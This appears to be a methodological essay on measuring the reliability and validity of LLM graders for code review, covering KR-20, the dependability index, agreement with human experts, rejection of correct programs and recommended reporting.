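KR-20 was 0.5223 for the grader's verdicts and 0.5231 for the gold labels. The 0.52 does not measure the grader's reliability, because a grader that made no errors would also get 0.5231. The formula has no term for the grader, because data from one grader with one prompt contain no variation between graders.

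The near-equality was partly luck. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.073 to 0.074. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.470, but the grader's errors were clustered, and 46 of the 85 fell in three of the 13 questions that remained. Errors that recur within an answer look like real differences between answers, and here they raised KR-20 to 0.522.

Zhu's simulation showed how much KR-20 depends on which answers are graded. Zhu kept the error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in the share of facts they contained. KR-20 averaged 0.01 when every answer had the same 50% chance of containing each fact, and 0.68 when that chance ranged from 10% to 90% across answers. Graders with error rates of 10% and 20% also got nearly the same coefficient, 0.451 and 0.457, because the second graded a more varied set of answers.

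Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) nevertheless use a similar ratio to judge models in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They set a minimum of 0.7 and interpret a low value as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that the ratio depends on the spread of the samples, and Choi and colleagues' own results support the objection. All seven models scored between 0.83 and 0.93 when rating the relevance of summaries on a five-point scale, but between 0.34 and 0.53 when giving yes-or-no ratings of whether dialogue was understandable. The same models can hardly have the fundamental capability in one case and lack it in the other. Choi and colleagues do test agreement with people separately, but only for graders that first pass the consistency test.

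### Why Φ(λ) is not the chance of a correct decision

The dependability index Φ(λ) is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark. It is easy to mistake for the probability of a correct pass-or-fail decision, because both depend on a pass mark and lie between 0 and 1. Suppose every pull request has a universe score one point above the pass mark, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. Φ(λ) is then 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50, but the probability of a correct decision is 0.84, because every pull request should pass and 84% do.

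Zhu's data show the same gap. The table also includes Livingston–Lewis accuracy, an older estimate of how often pass-or-fail decisions are correct. This estimate needs no gold labels.

| Pass mark, out of 10 | Grader's decisions that match gold | Φ(λ), grader | Φ(λ), gold labels | Livingston–Lewis, grader | Livingston–Lewis, gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.882 | 0.846 |
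| 5 | 0.928 | 0.600 | 0.543 | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.608 | 0.673 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

The gold labels are correct by construction, but they score below 1 on both statistics because both treat the checklist as a random facet. An answer with six of these ten facts might contain only four of another ten, and the statistics count that possible difference as error. This is reasonable for an examiner who will write a new checklist next year, but a team checking whether its grader applied the present checklist correctly needs the second column.

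At pass marks of 4 and 5, the grader's Φ(λ) is higher than that of the gold labels. The grader's bias toward leniency probably raised the coefficient by moving the average score from about 5.5 to 6.0, farther from both pass marks, which increased the (μ − λ)² term in the formula. At pass marks of 6 and 7, the same shift brought the average closer, and Φ(λ) fell below the gold value.

Zhu recommends recalculating every coefficient on gold labels. If the two values are close, the coefficient mostly describes the set of answers. A difference between them doesn't measure accuracy either, as the effect of leniency shows. The study used one model and artificial answers that repeated the checklist's wording, so its 4.72% error rate is probably lower than a realistic rubric would produce. The argument about what the statistics measure does not depend on that rate.

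### Agreement with human reviewers

Real code reviews have no labels that are correct by construction, so researchers usually compare graders with people. Zeng and colleagues asked three experts to choose the better review in each of 1,000 pairs from SWR-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same pairs in two ways, by matching each review against the reference issues and by giving it an overall score from 1 to 10. The table gives the ranges of Cohen's kappa.

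| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.56 to 0.63 |
| Experts with issue matching | 0.53 to 0.62 |
| Experts with overall scoring | 0.31 to 0.45 |
| Experts with BLEU | −0.41 to −0.35 |

The same model did the matching and the scoring, so the gap between them comes from the task it was given. BLEU, a formula that counts phrases shared by a review and a reference text, always returns the same value for the same input, so it has no run variance. Yet it agreed with the experts less often than expected by chance.

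Agreement was higher on the simpler question of whether a review had found a given reference issue, with kappa between 0.71 and 0.87 for every pairing of experts and graders.

MCR-Bench gives a similar ranking. Four developers marked which defects a sample of reviews had found, and Zheng and colleagues compared the resulting hit rates with automatic measures. Three graders had weighted kappas of 0.67 to 0.73 when they matched issues and 0.55 to 0.60 when they scored usefulness, relevance and clarity. This comparison favors matching, because the developers were matching defects too. The SWR-Bench study is the fairer test because its experts chose the better review overall.

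Agreement also depends on how researchers calculate it. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B rate review comments from 1 to 10. Two of them also rated 100 of the comments and settled their differences by discussion. The kappa between the model's ratings and these agreed ratings was 0.85 for relevance, 0.76 for conciseness and 0.64 for clarity. In the extended study, *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui, 2026), the figures for the same criteria are 0.99, 0.97 and 0.97.

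The second set uses quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. Ordinary kappa treats a 7 and an 8 as being as far apart as a 1 and a 10, so the weighted version suits this scale better. But weighted kappa depends heavily on how spread out the ratings are. If two raters differ by one point on a third of the comments and agree on the rest, their weighted kappa is about 0.97 when the ratings have a variance of 5, and 0.67 when the variance is 0.5.

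The extended study also compared Llama's ratings with those of two other models on 1,668 comments and found rank correlations from 0.33 for conciseness to 0.60 for relevance. Less variation among those comments might explain part of why these correlations are lower than 0.97, but the higher figure does not establish that any capable model would rate conciseness the same way.

### Graders that reject correct code

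Tests can replace human opinion when the question is whether a program works. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a task description and a program, and asked whether the program met the description. Each task came with a correct and a buggy version. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for a corrected program as well. The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks.

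| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

The longest prompt made every model reject more correct programs than the shortest did. But GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of the buggy programs when it gave only a verdict and none when it explained itself. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may reject fewer correct programs.

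A G study of these verdicts would find a large prompt effect for GPT-4o but could not show which prompt was right. Averaging over the three prompts would give a rejection rate of 53% for correct programs, twice the rate with the shortest prompt alone. Averaging over all five models with the longest prompt would give 55%.

The models also made similar mistakes. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, and 87% fell into four categories: false claims of faulty logic, false claims of errors at boundary values, invented requirements, and misreadings of the description. These four were the most common for all five models. The study doesn't report how often the models rejected the same programs, which would show how much of the error averaging across a panel of graders could remove.

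Jin and Chen reduced the problem by running the code. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, their filter tested both versions and overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix changed nothing or made it worse. With the longest prompt, the filter cut the average rejection rate for correct HumanEval programs from 54.8% to 16.3%, though most models also accepted buggy programs slightly more often. The filter used the benchmark's own tests, so a team with weaker tests should expect a smaller gain.

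### When the human raters disagree

Human labels also contain errors, which limit how closely even a perfect grader can agree with them. Suppose half of all comments identify a real defect, and each human rater independently misjudges 20% of them. Two raters then agree on 68% of the comments, a kappa of 0.36. A perfect grader agrees with either rater on 80%, a kappa of 0.60. In this simple case, the highest possible kappa with one rater is the square root of the kappa between raters. For VeeReview's failed calibration, where the raters' kappa was 0.154, the same rule would give a maximum of about 0.39.

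By this rule, a perfect grader would have reached about 0.75 to 0.79 in the SWR-Bench comparison. Issue matching reached 0.53 to 0.62, about the same as two experts compared with each other. This suggests that issue matching is about as accurate as another expert, who would also make many mistakes.

Taking the majority verdict of three such raters would reduce the error rate to about 10%, and a perfect grader's kappa with that verdict would be 0.79. Pereira and colleagues used a majority of three developers, whose agreement with one another ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched that majority on 71.7% of 60 comments. Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 83%. The mismatches may be errors by the grader or by the developers.

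These calculations assume that people and graders make errors independently. If both score confidently worded comments too highly, their agreement will overstate the grader's accuracy. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that scoring methods that don't measure the quality in question reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, so a moderate match with labels can be weak evidence that a grader measures that quality.

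### A reply on behalf of generalizability theory

Generalizability theory does not require a universe score to be correct, so none of this is a flaw in the theory. An investigator who has trustworthy labels can include them in the analysis.

Adding human raters is one way to look for error that all the models share. The grader facet then has two fixed types, human and model, as in the essay study by Song and colleagues, and the interaction between comments and grader types shows how differently the two groups rank the comments. But a universe score averaged equally over both types still contains half of any error that all the models share.

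If the labels are more trustworthy than the graders, they work better as a criterion. The investigator subtracts the correct score from each grader's score and decomposes the differences, d. For an average over n random graders, the mean squared error is

μ_d² + σ²_d(p) + [σ²_d(m) + σ²_d(pm)]/n

The first term is the squared average bias, and the second is the variance of the errors that all graders share on particular comments. Neither shrinks as graders are added. If the three terms are 0.25, 0.40 and 0.90/n, the mean squared error is 1.55 with one grader and 0.75 with nine, and it cannot fall below 0.65. The ordinary decomposition counts the 0.40 as signal, although comparison with the labels shows that it is error.

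A grader still needs to be reliable, because low reliability limits how strongly its scores can correlate with an outside criterion. In classical test theory, if the errors in the scores are independent of the criterion, the correlation cannot exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. A grader with a reliability of 0.36 therefore can't correlate above 0.60 with bug counts, human ratings or any other such criterion. This limit contradicts the argument in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that reliability and validity place no bound on each other.

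This limit helps to interpret a disappointing validity study. Suppose a grader's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.50, and the reliabilities are 0.80 for the grader and 0.50 for the humans. Dividing the correlation by √(0.80 × 0.50) gives 0.79, the estimated correlation without random error. Most of the shortfall then comes from noisy ratings, and adding human raters would raise the observed correlation more than improving the grader's rubric would. The correction can't remove errors that the grader and the humans share.

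### What to report beside a coefficient

Zhu proposes four lines of disclosure, which carry over to code review with small changes:

- **The set of items.** The number of pull requests, repositories and reference issues, and the spread of the correct scores.
- **The gold comparison.** Each coefficient calculated on the grader's verdicts and again on correct labels, if only for a labeled subset.
- **The name of the index.** Φ(λ) reported as a dependability coefficient and never compared with a percentage of correct decisions.
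- **The errors.** How often the grader accepts what it should reject and rejects what it should accept, overall and for each rubric item, with intervals that treat related items as a group.

Only the last line describes the grader directly, and it can help identify what to fix. In Zhu's data, 5 of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those five could remove a large share of the errors. The report should also count failed outputs. Zhu's grader was correct in 92.8% of decisions at a pass mark of 5, but in only 79.5% if the 30 answers without usable verdicts count as errors.

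A report of how well a grader agrees with people should also say how well the human raters agreed with one another before any discussion. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests agents that write tools for finding bugs, reports both, along with the full counts. Its grader and the majority of three human raters agreed on 556 of 600 judgements, for a kappa of 0.85. The counts show that the grader accepted 23 of the 268 cases that people rejected and rejected 21 of the 332 that they accepted. A team without human labels can't report any of this, and should describe its coefficient as a property of the grader, the prompt and the chosen pull requests together.
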